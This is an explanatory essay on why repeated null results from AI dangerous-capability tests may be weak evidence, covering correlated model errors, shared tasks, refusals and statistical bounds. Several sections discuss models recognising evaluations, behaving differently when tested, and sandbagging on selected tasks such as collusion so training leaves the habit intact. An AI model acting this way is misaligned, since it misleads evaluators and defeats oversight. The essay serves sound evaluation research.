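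Joint testing by government institutes from several countries is not necessarily a comparison between independent teams, because the institutes may use the same tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise with participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Of the 158 tasks in the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, 148 came from seven public datasets and Kenya's institute wrote the other ten.

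Singapore's institute ran the main tests with one tool, on two models. The participants translated the tasks into eight other languages and then judged the results in those languages. Two language models also judged every result, and the human judges could see the models' verdicts. Agreement between the human and model judges is therefore weaker confirmation than if the humans had not seen those verdicts.

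A shared error in the tasks or the tool could have affected the results in all nine languages. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, and its results aren't capability nulls because it also examined whether models behaved safely. But a reader who assumed from the list of participants that nine teams had tested the models separately would greatly overcount the evidence. France and South Korea did run their own variations, which come closer to a comparison of methods.

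Adan and colleagues found a similar division of work when they examined the documented roles of ten institutes in the network's three published joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from judging outputs to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues relied on published documents, which may omit some work, and they caution that these roles don't show whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation on its own.

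None of this measures how often separate AI evaluation teams miss the same capability. Knight and Leveson could count joint failures because they had 27 programs, a million inputs and a reference program that supplied the right answers. An evaluator with ten null results has no reference program to show which of them are misses. Knight and Leveson's programs also failed on only about 0.07% of inputs, so one failure could make another 26 times more likely. If evaluators miss a capability half the time, one miss can at most double the probability of the next. The tenfold excess in joint failures therefore can't be used as an estimate for AI evaluation.

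The programmers also could not revise their work after handing it in, whereas evaluators can read the records of failed attempts, notice that a tool was broken, and try again. Evaluators can learn from other teams as well, which may spread a mistaken assumption but may also correct one. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written programs for its 777 aircraft partly because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Those conversations were an important way of finding errors in the requirements.

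## Failures that share a model or a model family

A new team with its own harness and tasks still tests the same model. If something inside the model keeps a capability from appearing, every team records a null result, whatever its methods. Testing several models helps only to the extent that the models differ, and models from separate companies can have a lot in common.

### Refusals

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so a model that could help with a weapon may refuse every test that openly asks for such help. Testers can recognize an outright refusal and exclude it. A vague or incomplete answer is harder to interpret because it could come from refusal training or ignorance.

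Developers can remove this cause by testing a helpful-only version of the model, one without the refusal training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), the document that accompanied the model's release, describes such a test on harmful influence campaigns. The fully trained model refused, and the helpful-only version stayed well below the capability needed to run such a campaign on its own.

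Only the helpful-only result is evidence about capability, since a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the skill. A poor harness or a badly designed task could still have caused the helpful-only null, but refusal training didn't. When a system card covers only the released version, readers can't rule out refusal training as the cause of a null.

### Recognising a test

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from, and chose the questions separately for each model because a fixed set had understated some models' ability.

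The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is chance. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

These scores depend partly on the choice of transcripts. All the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as closer to real use, and the public conversations in the collection may not resemble any company's actual traffic. Li and colleagues treat direct questioning as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, but they did not test whether the models answer honestly, and the bound holds only if they do.

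Models' unprompted remarks are a poor measure of whether they recognize tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results that AISI obtained for Anthropic. When AISI asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models mentioned a test spontaneously fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that recognition was falling, when it had more than tripled.

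Other 2026 system cards use different measures, so their figures aren't comparable. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), the card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that the model mentioned the test in about 9% of transcripts from one behavioural evaluation. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more such remarks than in earlier models. It also reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

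The news outlet Transformer (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also mentioned tests much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Apollo Research therefore discounted its own results for Astra. OpenAI's system card for Astra lists test recognition among the limitations of its alignment evaluations. Both concerns are about tests for misbehaviour. A model that recognises such a test may behave better, but that doesn't mean it will do worse on a test of skill.

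The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's results is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about tests had little effect on what they did, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *The Evaluation Differential* cites internal signs of recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations, yet strong models pass most of that benchmark. Recognition may raise a score if a model uses it to find a shortcut.

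A model could also hold back on tests. Recognizing that it is being tested doesn't by itself make a null result miss a real capability, but it makes it possible for several null results to be wrong for the same reason, one that testers can't remove by changing their tasks.

### One decision behind every result

Kaur considers a model that, once it infers that it is being tested, chooses one way of behaving and follows it in every test. The testers then see only the consequences of that choice. If the model would make the same choice with or without the capability, the results look the same in both cases, and more tests won't distinguish them.

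More generally, the results can't carry more information about the capability than the model's decision does. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that no later step can add information about the original source. If the model chooses between two ways of behaving, its decision carries at most one bit, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question, so all the tests together also carry at most one bit on average, however many there are.

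Repeated nulls from one model are limited as evidence in the same way as nulls that share a flaw. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a capable model would settle on behaviour that produces a null every time. The likelihood ratio against the capability can then never exceed 5. Someone who started from even odds would still give the model about a 17% chance of having the capability. Using different teams, harnesses and tasks wouldn't lower that figure, because the cause lies in the model.

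The argument depends on the model making one decision for all the tests. Suppose instead that a capable model judges each test separately, recognises 90% of them, fails every test it recognises, and passes half of the rest. Each test then has a 5% chance of detecting the capability. Ten nulls give a likelihood ratio of 1.7 and a hundred give about 169, provided that recognising one test doesn't make the model more likely to recognise the next. That assumption is doubtful for tests written in the same style, because a model would probably recognise or miss them together.

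Kaur argues for this but does not prove it. The theorem is well established, but whether any particular model behaves this way is an open question. She raises the argument while asking whether adaptive testing, in which each attempt builds on the last, could escape the limits she derives for benchmarks. She concludes only that a single decision of this kind would probably tighten those limits.

She also points out that testers may calibrate their method by measuring how often it works on a control model known to have the capability. If the target model behaves differently under test, that rate will be too high for the target, and its null results will be weaker evidence than testers would calculate from that rate.

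### When several models fail

Testing more models reduces the risk that one model's peculiarities explain all the nulls. But if six models fail at a task, the evidence that current AI can't do it is weaker the more often models fail together for other reasons.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm, compared with about 13% and 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers.

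Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models of similar size or with the same base architecture. On Hugging Face, a shared company added about 7 percentage points to agreement and a shared architecture about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. Company names did not always predict agreement. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

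Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. Their measure of similarity uses the probabilities that two models assign to each answer and subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, so that one company's closely related models could not produce the result.

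The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubted that difficulty explained the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but the researchers did not establish a cause.

For a run of nulls, it matters only whether two models both fail, not whether they give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. An evaluator who looked only at the matching errors would have greatly overestimated how often all the models failed.

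A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues is more relevant to null results. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had chosen independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. With the models, about 20% received none. By the evidential count defined earlier, 20 rejections were worth about 5.6 independent ones. However, some of these applicants may have been poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject, so the 20% isn't a count of joint mistakes.

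### Problems that every model fails

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same problem. Every model failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems with open-ended answers, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%. This gap shows, in real models, the weakness of pairwise correlations described earlier.

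The format of the questions also mattered. Chen found that at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. When he removed the answer options from 79 such questions, all the models failed the same ten. When many models choose from a short list of options, at least one is likely to guess correctly, but a model is unlikely to guess a working attack on a computer network. Dangerous-capability tests that require a complete solution are therefore more like the questions without answer options, where joint failure was more common.

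Chen's paper is a single-author preprint from a company, and its main result rests on 17 problems. Language models also graded the open-ended science answers. More importantly, a joint failure isn't necessarily a joint miss. If a problem is beyond all 67 models, their failures correctly indicate that. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of numerical estimates, lists several other possible sources of correlated errors, including similar training text, the way questions are built and mistakes in the answer key. None of these studies can supply a joint miss rate for a dangerous capability.

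*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between five models' results on 500 calculation problems, so their failures overlapped only partly. Testing a second model can therefore add evidence, but how much depends on how it differs from the one already tested.

### Why six models may count as little more than two

Suppose three models from each of two families fail at a task that a model built with current AI methods could do. Each family has a 50% chance of a gap in its shared training that makes all its models fail. Without the gap, each model has a 90% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. A single model then fails with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, as in the opening example.

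All three models in one family fail with probability 0.5005, almost always because of the gap. If the two families' gaps are independent, all six models fail with probability of about 0.25, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.0. Testing only one model from each family would give a ratio of 3.3, while six independent models with the same miss rate would give 36.

| Failing models | Joint miss rate | Likelihood ratio |
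|---|---|---|
| One from each of two families | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Three from each of two families | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Six with independent misses | 0.028 | 36 |

The six failures have an evidential count of 2.3. Once one model from each of the two families has failed, the other four failures mostly help rule out an unlucky attempt, which was already a minor explanation. A failure by a model from a third family would add much more evidence.

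Real families may share gaps. If there is also a 10% chance that both families have the same gap, the ratio for all six models falls to 3.1. If every other family would have that gap too, testing more families could never raise the ratio above 10. On Chen's harder multiple-choice set, the average correlation between failures was 0.402 within families and 0.380 across them. Some of this correlation comes from questions that are hard for every model, but the result gives little reason to assume that a different company's model will fail independently.

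### How old nulls expire

Null results from earlier models are also weak evidence about a new one, even when they were correct, because they can go out of date quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the news outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

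The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, while Epoch's corrected version of June 2026 has 43. Epoch's update addressed errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had rejected every correct answer, the best launch score on the remaining problems would have been only about 9%, so the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

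The failures of 2025 probably reflected what models could do at the time. They became poor evidence about the best available model because that model changed, which would be true even if the original tests were sound.

Even a very long record of null results from older models is weak evidence that a new model lacks a capability. Suppose that if the new model has the capability, there is a 90% chance that it is the first in its family to have it. In that case, the older models would fail every test with probability at least 0.9, so their nulls can't give a likelihood ratio above 1/0.9, or about 1.11, in favor of the new model lacking the capability. A thousand more tests of the older models would make their own inability more certain but wouldn't change that limit.

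Repeating the old tests on the new model produces new evidence, but the tests may miss capabilities at a different rate than they did on the old model. The old computing budget may be too small for the new model, as in AISI's tests, and the new model may recognise tests that its predecessor did not.

### Predicting the next result from a trend

One reply is that models in a family often improve steadily, so their past results can help predict the next one. If each new model has gained a few points on a set of tasks, a forecaster may have good reason to expect another small gain. The older results are then useful as a record of the rate of progress, even though the old nulls no longer show what current models can't do.

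This works best when the earlier models passed some of the tasks. Models can improve steadily and still score zero many times in a row, and those zeros show no trend. For illustration, if the odds of solving a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem had multiplied by the same factor every month, both before the launch and between the two scores, the score would have been about 0.3% six months before the launch. A model would most likely have failed all 50 problems then. Six months after the launch, the score would have been about 48%.

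Two scores on different versions of a test can't establish that curve, but the curve shows why a series of nulls need not mean that progress has stalled. It also shows why testers should include easier tasks, or tasks with measurable steps, on which weaker models can make some progress.

A forecast also requires comparable testing methods and a new model that continues the same line of development. The old rate may not continue if the developer changes how it trains the model or the testers change the harness. The forecast is therefore more useful for a small update to a well-studied family than for a model with far more training or a new way of working.

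A null result can be informative when it contradicts the trend across earlier models. Suppose successive models passed 20%, 45% and 70% of a set of preliminary hacking tasks, and the next one passed none. A broken tool, a refusal or a change in behaviour under test would be more likely than a sudden loss of skill. Testers should check for these causes before counting the result as evidence that the model lacks the skill.

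## The case for counting repeated nulls

Shared causes weaken the evidence from a run of nulls but don't eliminate it. In the shared-flaw example with s = 0.1 and d = 0.5, ten nulls still give a likelihood ratio of about ten. Several of the arguments for giving repeated nulls more weight than that hold up, but they usually support a narrower claim than that the model lacks the capability.

### When the behaviour would be common

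Kaur, of the security company APIsec's research group, disagrees with critics who regard safety benchmarks as nearly worthless. She argues that the absence of a behaviour is informative when the behaviour would otherwise be common. On 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, a model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful outputs, and a model with a 0.5% rate about half as many. A run with no harmful outputs favours the lower rate by the factor of about 14 given earlier. Kaur measures evidence in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. That run provides 3.8 bits, compared with 2.8 for a run with exactly one harmful output.

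That comparison is less favourable to clean sheets than it sounds, because at these rates a single harmful output in 520 also favours the lower rate. The more harmful model would usually produce several. If the lower rate is always half the higher one, a clean sheet and a single harmful output support opposite conclusions only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%. The clean sheet is the stronger evidence only when that rate is above about 0.13%. At 0.2%, for example, a clean sheet provides 0.75 bits of evidence for the lower rate, and one harmful output provides 0.25 bits for the higher. At 0.01%, one harmful output provides 26 times as much evidence as a clean sheet.

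Kaur's method is more useful for working out in advance how much evidence a decision needs. The required likelihood ratio is the starting odds that the model is dangerous, multiplied by how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay needlessly. If the odds are even and releasing a dangerous model is 100 times worse, the ratio has to be 100. At a 1% harm rate, 915 clean prompts would reach that ratio, but at 0.01% it would take about 92,000.

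Some decisions need much weaker evidence. Someone who gives the model a 10% chance of being dangerous, and considers a missed danger 50 times as bad as a false alarm, needs a likelihood ratio of only 5.6. Four nulls in the shared-flaw example give a ratio of 6.4, which is enough.

Kaur acknowledges that her figures depend on the trials being roughly independent. If the 520 prompts form 52 groups of ten with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the factor of 14 falls to about 6 under a beta-binomial model. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 2.

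A possible shared flaw weakens the evidence even more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the grading program can't recognise harmful outputs at all. The factor then falls from 14 to 1.6. A working grader would return all nulls only 0.5% of the time for the more harmful model and 7% of the time for the other. A broken grader is therefore the most likely explanation for all nulls, and it would return them for either model.

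The argument is stronger for skilled testers than for fixed lists of prompts. For a red-team campaign with the 90% and 10% elicitation rates from Kaur's earlier illustration, two independent failures give a ratio of 81. But Kaur warns that a whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the replies to earlier ones. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Even then, two operators who learned the same techniques may miss the same behaviour.

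### When a model fails a necessary step

Evaluators can also test an easier skill that the dangerous task requires. If a model can't write a working program, that is already good evidence that it can't do hacking tasks that require one, so it doesn't matter that failing ten such tasks adds very little.

Developers use this reasoning in safety cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes these as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. A safety case makes an inability argument when it relies on the model lacking dangerous capabilities. For example, Anthropic argued in its 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models that a model without the skills to solve a certain class of hacking puzzles would be unlikely to carry out attacks on its own or give experts much help.

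Necessary steps make good tests because a capable model should nearly always pass them. If it would pass a step 95% of the time, one null gives a likelihood ratio of 20 and two independent nulls give 400. In the opening example, each test missed with probability 0.55, so it took ten independent nulls to reach about 400. Weaker models can also pass some of the easier steps, which helps show that the test works.

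However, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that this works only if success at the step is necessary for the dangerous task. A model that can't find a flaw in a program might still get into a network by persuading an employee to reveal a password. If there is a 5% chance that a capable model would fail the step and succeed by another route, nulls on that step cannot give a ratio above 20. The ceiling is again 1/*s*, but here *s* comes from doubt about whether the step is necessary rather than from a broken tool.

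Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think evaluators may be able to justify the assumption for human misuse, provided they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They are not sure how anyone could justify it for models acting on their own, which might use methods that don't require the skills people need.

Developers also test for precursor skills, which they expect a model to acquire before the dangerous ones. A null result is then supposed to mean that the dangerous skills are still some way off. According to Barnett and Thiergart, nobody has a method for predicting how large the gap will be, or whether there will be one. If both kinds of skill depend on some third factor, a model may acquire them at the same time.

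A failure on an easy step can also be too surprising to be good evidence that the model lacks the capability. If a model writes complex software for its users but can't produce a ten-line script in the test, the harness is more likely to be at fault than the model. The argument works best for a step that a capable model would find easy but that the tested model could plausibly be unable to do.

### Matching the people who might misuse the model

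Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two uses of elicitation. Evaluators may want to know what a human attacker could get a model to do, or what the model itself might do in deployment that it didn't do in the test.

For the question about attackers, a null is enough if the testers were at least as good at eliciting the capability as the attackers would be. It doesn't have to show that the capability is absent. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled.

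This partly answers the objection about shared flaws. If the testers and the attackers use the same poor prompting method, the attackers will miss the capability too, as the testers' null predicts. The flaws that matter are those the attackers would avoid, such as a bug in the testers' harness. An evaluator who makes only this narrower claim can reasonably use a lower value of *s*.

The claim also has a time limit, because attackers can adopt better methods as researchers publish them. Redwood Research proposes repeating the evaluation as methods improve. This works while the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can respond to a bad result. Once the developer releases the model's parameters, it can't take them back, and no red team can find in advance everything the research community may later discover.

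Arguing from nulls to what the model itself might do is harder. The developer has to list the reasons the model might underperform on a test and then argue that training has removed them. Helpful-only training probably removes a general aversion to harmful tasks, because the aversion would also affect that training and the developer could correct it. Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) may survive if the model does it only on a few important tasks.

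Fine-tuning on the tested skill can remove sandbagging if the model also sandbags on the training examples. Redwood Research describes a developer who trains on five dangerous tasks and tests on five others. If the model sandbags only on collusion (secretly cooperating with other AI systems) and that task is in the test set, training never corrects it. The null result on collusion is then wrong, even though the other four test results may be accurate.

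A model that sandbags on only a few tasks may leave a suspicious gap in its abilities. If it sandbags on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the habit. Null results are therefore more convincing when evaluators can predict a model's performance from its other skills. Redwood Research notes that nobody knows what performance to expect for some skills, such as a model's ability to manipulate its own internal activity to fool a monitor.

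### Whether repetition can show that a test works

Another defence of repeated nulls is that consistent results suggest a reliable instrument. Philosophers of science have debated a related idea, the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, evidence from independent sources confirms a hypothesis more than the same amount of evidence from one source. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found exceptions, where results from one instrument confirm a hypothesis more than results from several independent ones.

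*Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models an instrument as either perfectly reliable or giving random results. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and otherwise returns a positive result 20% of the time whether or not the hypothesis is true. Two positives from the same instrument then give a likelihood ratio of 7.25 in favour of the hypothesis, compared with 5.1 for one positive from each of two separate instruments of this kind.

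Two positives from one instrument are stronger evidence here than two from separate instruments, because an instrument that gave random results would return two positives in a row only 4% of the time. The second positive is therefore evidence that the instrument is reliable, which makes the first more convincing too. A second positive from a different instrument is weaker evidence that the first instrument is reliable.

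This reasoning doesn't carry over to nulls from capability tests, because a broken test usually returns a null every time. In the shared-flaw example, two nulls give a ratio of 3.1 if the tests share the possible flaw and 3.3 if each has its own 10% chance of a flaw. For ten nulls, the ratios are 9.9 and 395. The formula behind Eckhardt and Lee's model implies that, if there are no false alarms, nulls from tests with separate possible flaws are always at least as strong evidence as nulls from tests that share a possible flaw of the same probability.

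Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, made a similar point about the original debate, arguing that the thesis holds again if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random. The thesis runs into difficulties again when sources can be partly independent, and in some extensions of Claveau's model it fails even when the sources are probably reliable. But a crashed tool or a cut-off prompt is much closer to Claveau's biased source than to a random one.

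*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) uses assumptions even closer to capability testing. In its model, reliable instruments make random errors, and biased ones don't always give the biased result. Likewise, a sound capability test can miss a capability by chance, and a flawed one may occasionally detect it.

Repetition can rule out a grader that passes attempts at random. If it passed half of them, only one in 1,024 sets of ten attempts would be all nulls, so ten nulls are strong evidence against that fault. But this only confirms that the test doesn't produce false successes, and the concern with nulls is that it might produce false failures.

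If a flaw always produces nulls, repeated nulls make it more probable that the flaw is present. In the shared-flaw example, if the odds that the model has the capability start out even, ten nulls raise the probability of a shared flaw from 10% to 18%. After those nulls, the probability is 99% if the model has the capability and still 10% if it doesn't.

How much the nulls count against the tests therefore depends on how strongly the evaluator expected the capability:

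| Chance of capability before testing | Chance of shared flaw after ten nulls | Chance of capability after ten nulls |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 18% | 9.2% |
| 90% | 52% | 48% |

In the last row, there is about a 47% chance that the model has the capability and the tests are broken, and it is equally likely that the tests work and the model lacks the capability. Ninety more nulls would hardly change these probabilities, but one demonstration that the tests can detect the capability in another model would change them a great deal.

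In the first row, by contrast, the nulls are good evidence that the capability is absent. An evaluator who has good independent reasons to doubt that a model has the capability, such as its small size or narrow training data, can reasonably treat a run of nulls as confirmation.

### When a few failures are better than none

Software engineers face a similar problem when a system passes every test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who has seen many failure-free tests of, say, a nuclear reactor's protection system. The assessor wants to be confident that the probability of failure is below some bound but isn't sure the tests were independent.

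When their results are applied to AI, a model showing the dangerous behaviour corresponds to a software failure, and a run of nulls corresponds to a failure-free record. They explain that a record can be misleadingly clean, for example because the inputs are unusually easy and don't trigger failures, or because the checking program doesn't detect them. The equivalents in capability testing are tasks or prompts that don't bring the capability out, and a grader that doesn't detect success.

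The model has two unknowns, the probability *x* that a test ends in failure and the probability λ that a test fails if the previous one did. The tests are independent if λ = *x*, and results tend to cluster if λ is greater than *x*. When λ = 1, every result repeats the first, so the probability of a clean record is 1 − *x* however many tests the assessor runs.

The assessor can specify only some of their prior beliefs. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, and thinks there is some chance that results cluster. Salako and Zhao then search every complete set of prior beliefs that fits these statements and report the lowest confidence in the bound that any of them allows.

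As clean tests accumulate, this worst-case confidence rises, peaks and then falls. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao prove that, with more fully specified prior beliefs about the failure rate, it eventually falls towards zero if there is any chance that test results are positively correlated. Even very reliable software should fail at some point in a long enough series of tests, so a record with no failures becomes hard to explain unless the results are correlated.

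A small doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion drawn from them. Suppose software that certainly has some faults passes 100,000 tests. If the results are assumed to be independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is about 1 in 21,000. Allowing a 0.35% chance that they are positively correlated raises the worst-case bound to 1 in 10.

The same rise and fall occurs in Kaur's example if there is a 10% chance that the grader is broken. The likelihood ratio in favour of a 0.5% harm rate over a 1% rate peaks at about 2.1 after 280 clean prompts, then drops to 1.6 after 520 and 1.06 after 1,000. A model with a 0.5% harm rate would almost certainly produce at least one harmful output in 1,000 prompts, so 1,000 clean results are mostly evidence of a broken grader.

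Confidence doesn't collapse in this way if the software might have no faults. If θ is the probability that it is faultless and φ is the probability of positive correlation, the worst-case confidence levels off at very nearly θ/(θ + φ). A model that lacks a capability is like faultless software, because it returns a null every time. In the shared-flaw example, θ is 0.5 and φ is 0.05, the probability that the model has the capability *and* the tests share a flaw. The limit is then 91%, so the chance that the model has the capability is still 9%, as before.

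A record that includes a few failures can eventually support more confidence than a clean one. Salako and Zhao illustrate this with self-driving cars and a bound of one fatal event per 100 million miles. A mixed record rules out the possibility that every result repeats the first. If a long run of successes follows, the best remaining explanation is a low failure rate, and confidence can approach certainty. But each additional failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed, and if the assessor's initial doubts are strong enough, testing can't produce any worst-case confidence.

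The lesson applies directly to tests that measure *how often* a model produces harmful outputs. Three harmful outputs in 10,000 show that the grader can recognise harm, which a result of zero may leave in doubt. The lesson doesn't apply directly to tests of whether a model has a capability, because one genuine success shows that it does. Evaluators running those tests therefore have to look for successes elsewhere, by using the same harness and grader on easier tasks or other models.

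Salako and Zhao calculate worst cases, which may be far more pessimistic than an assessor's actual beliefs, and they don't conclude that clean records are useless. They advise gathering evidence against the pessimistic explanations before relying on more tests. For AI, this would include checking that the grader marks correct answers as correct.

### How developers argue from nulls

Outsiders can assess these arguments only if developers explain how their results support their conclusions, and developers often haven't. In 2025 Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It said the model did not yet consistently or completely help users through the key bottleneck stages. It mentioned open-ended red-teaming but published results only from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for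 comparison. Readers couldn't tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or would be safe even if it were stronger than one.

Anthropic likewise concluded in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons. It gave thresholds for many individual tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which results its conclusion depended on, so readers couldn't tell whether the null results it relied on shared a method.

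The thresholds can be just as unclear. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, so nobody could calculate how many nulls would be enough.

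SaferAI graded companies on what their documents commit them to, and their actual practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median of 18%, so companies could improve a lot without new methods.

Developers also have to decide how to count repeated attempts at one task. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. Anthropic at one time planned to count such a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It reasoned that developers could probably get a model that succeeds 10% of the time to succeed much more often. Under that rule, nine nulls and one success count as a pass rather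 than the 10% score that averaging would give.

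## Measuring shared misses on models known to have the capability

Evaluators can measure how often a set of tests misses together by running the whole set on many positive controls, which are models already known to have the capability. Every null on a positive control is a miss, so the share of these models on which every test returns a null directly estimates the joint miss rate. Evaluators can't get this estimate from a run of nulls on a model whose capability is unknown, because they don't know whether any of those nulls are misses.

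### Counting joint misses

Suppose evaluators try two elicitation methods, A and B, on 100 positive controls, and each method misses 30 of them. Both methods could miss the same control anywhere from 0 to 30 times. Here are two possible results:

| Result | Controls, if misses are independent | Controls, if misses are mostly shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods detect the capability | 49 | 65 |
| Only A detects it | 21 | 5 |
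| Only B detects it | 21 | 5 |
| Both miss it | 9 | 25 |
| Likelihood ratio from two nulls | 11 | 4 |

One null from either method gives a ratio of 3.3. A null from the other method raises the ratio to 11 in the first case, but only to 4 in the second, because B also misses 25 of the 30 controls that A misses.

The same count works for any number of methods, but evaluators have to record which method succeeded on which control, because they can't work out the joint misses from each method's total.

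The controls also have to go through the same harness, budget and grading as the model under test. Otherwise the count leaves out misses caused by flaws in those parts. For example, GPT-4 Turbo passed all of Meta's buffer-overflow tests in Google's Naptime harness, which makes it a positive control. Its failures under Meta's original prompt would have exposed the problem with that prompt.

### How many controls a claim needs

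If none of 30 independent controls is a joint miss, the joint miss rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Evaluators can therefore claim a likelihood ratio of only about 10. Adding twenty more tests to the set doesn't raise that ratio unless evaluators also run the larger set on more controls.

| Independent controls | Upper bound with no joint miss | Ratio | Upper bound with one joint miss | Ratio |
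|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3.9 | 39% | 2.5 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10.5 | 15% | 6.7 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 34 | 4.7% | 21 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 | 1.6% | 64 |

These bounds are deliberately cautious. Someone who initially considered every joint miss rate equally likely would use the average rate, instead of the upper bound, after seeing the controls. With no joint miss in 30 controls, that average is 1 in 32, which gives a ratio of 32. The ratio still grows only in proportion to the number of controls, so this approach still requires many of them.

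Multiplying the methods' separate miss rates to get a joint miss rate assumes that the misses are independent, and 30 controls with no joint miss are too few to justify that assumption. Five methods that each miss 30% of controls would all miss the same control with probability 0.0024 if the misses were independent, for a ratio of about 410. If the true joint miss rate were 2%, the ratio would be only 50, yet 30 controls would still show no joint miss about 55% of the time.

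The controls must also be independent. If evaluators make ten copies of each of three models by the same procedure, and copies of one model always give the same result, they have three independent controls instead of 30. With no joint misses, the upper bound on the joint miss rate is then 63% and the ratio is 1.6.

### How evaluators make controls

The simplest control is a stronger or later model that shows the skill openly. But such a model may need less help to show the skill than one that only just has it, so tests will probably miss the skill less often in the control. Evaluators can also fine-tune a model until it has the skill, though the training may leave the model unusually ready to use it. If the skill is dangerous, both kinds of control are dangerous too, so evaluators may prefer to use a harmless skill that requires similar work.

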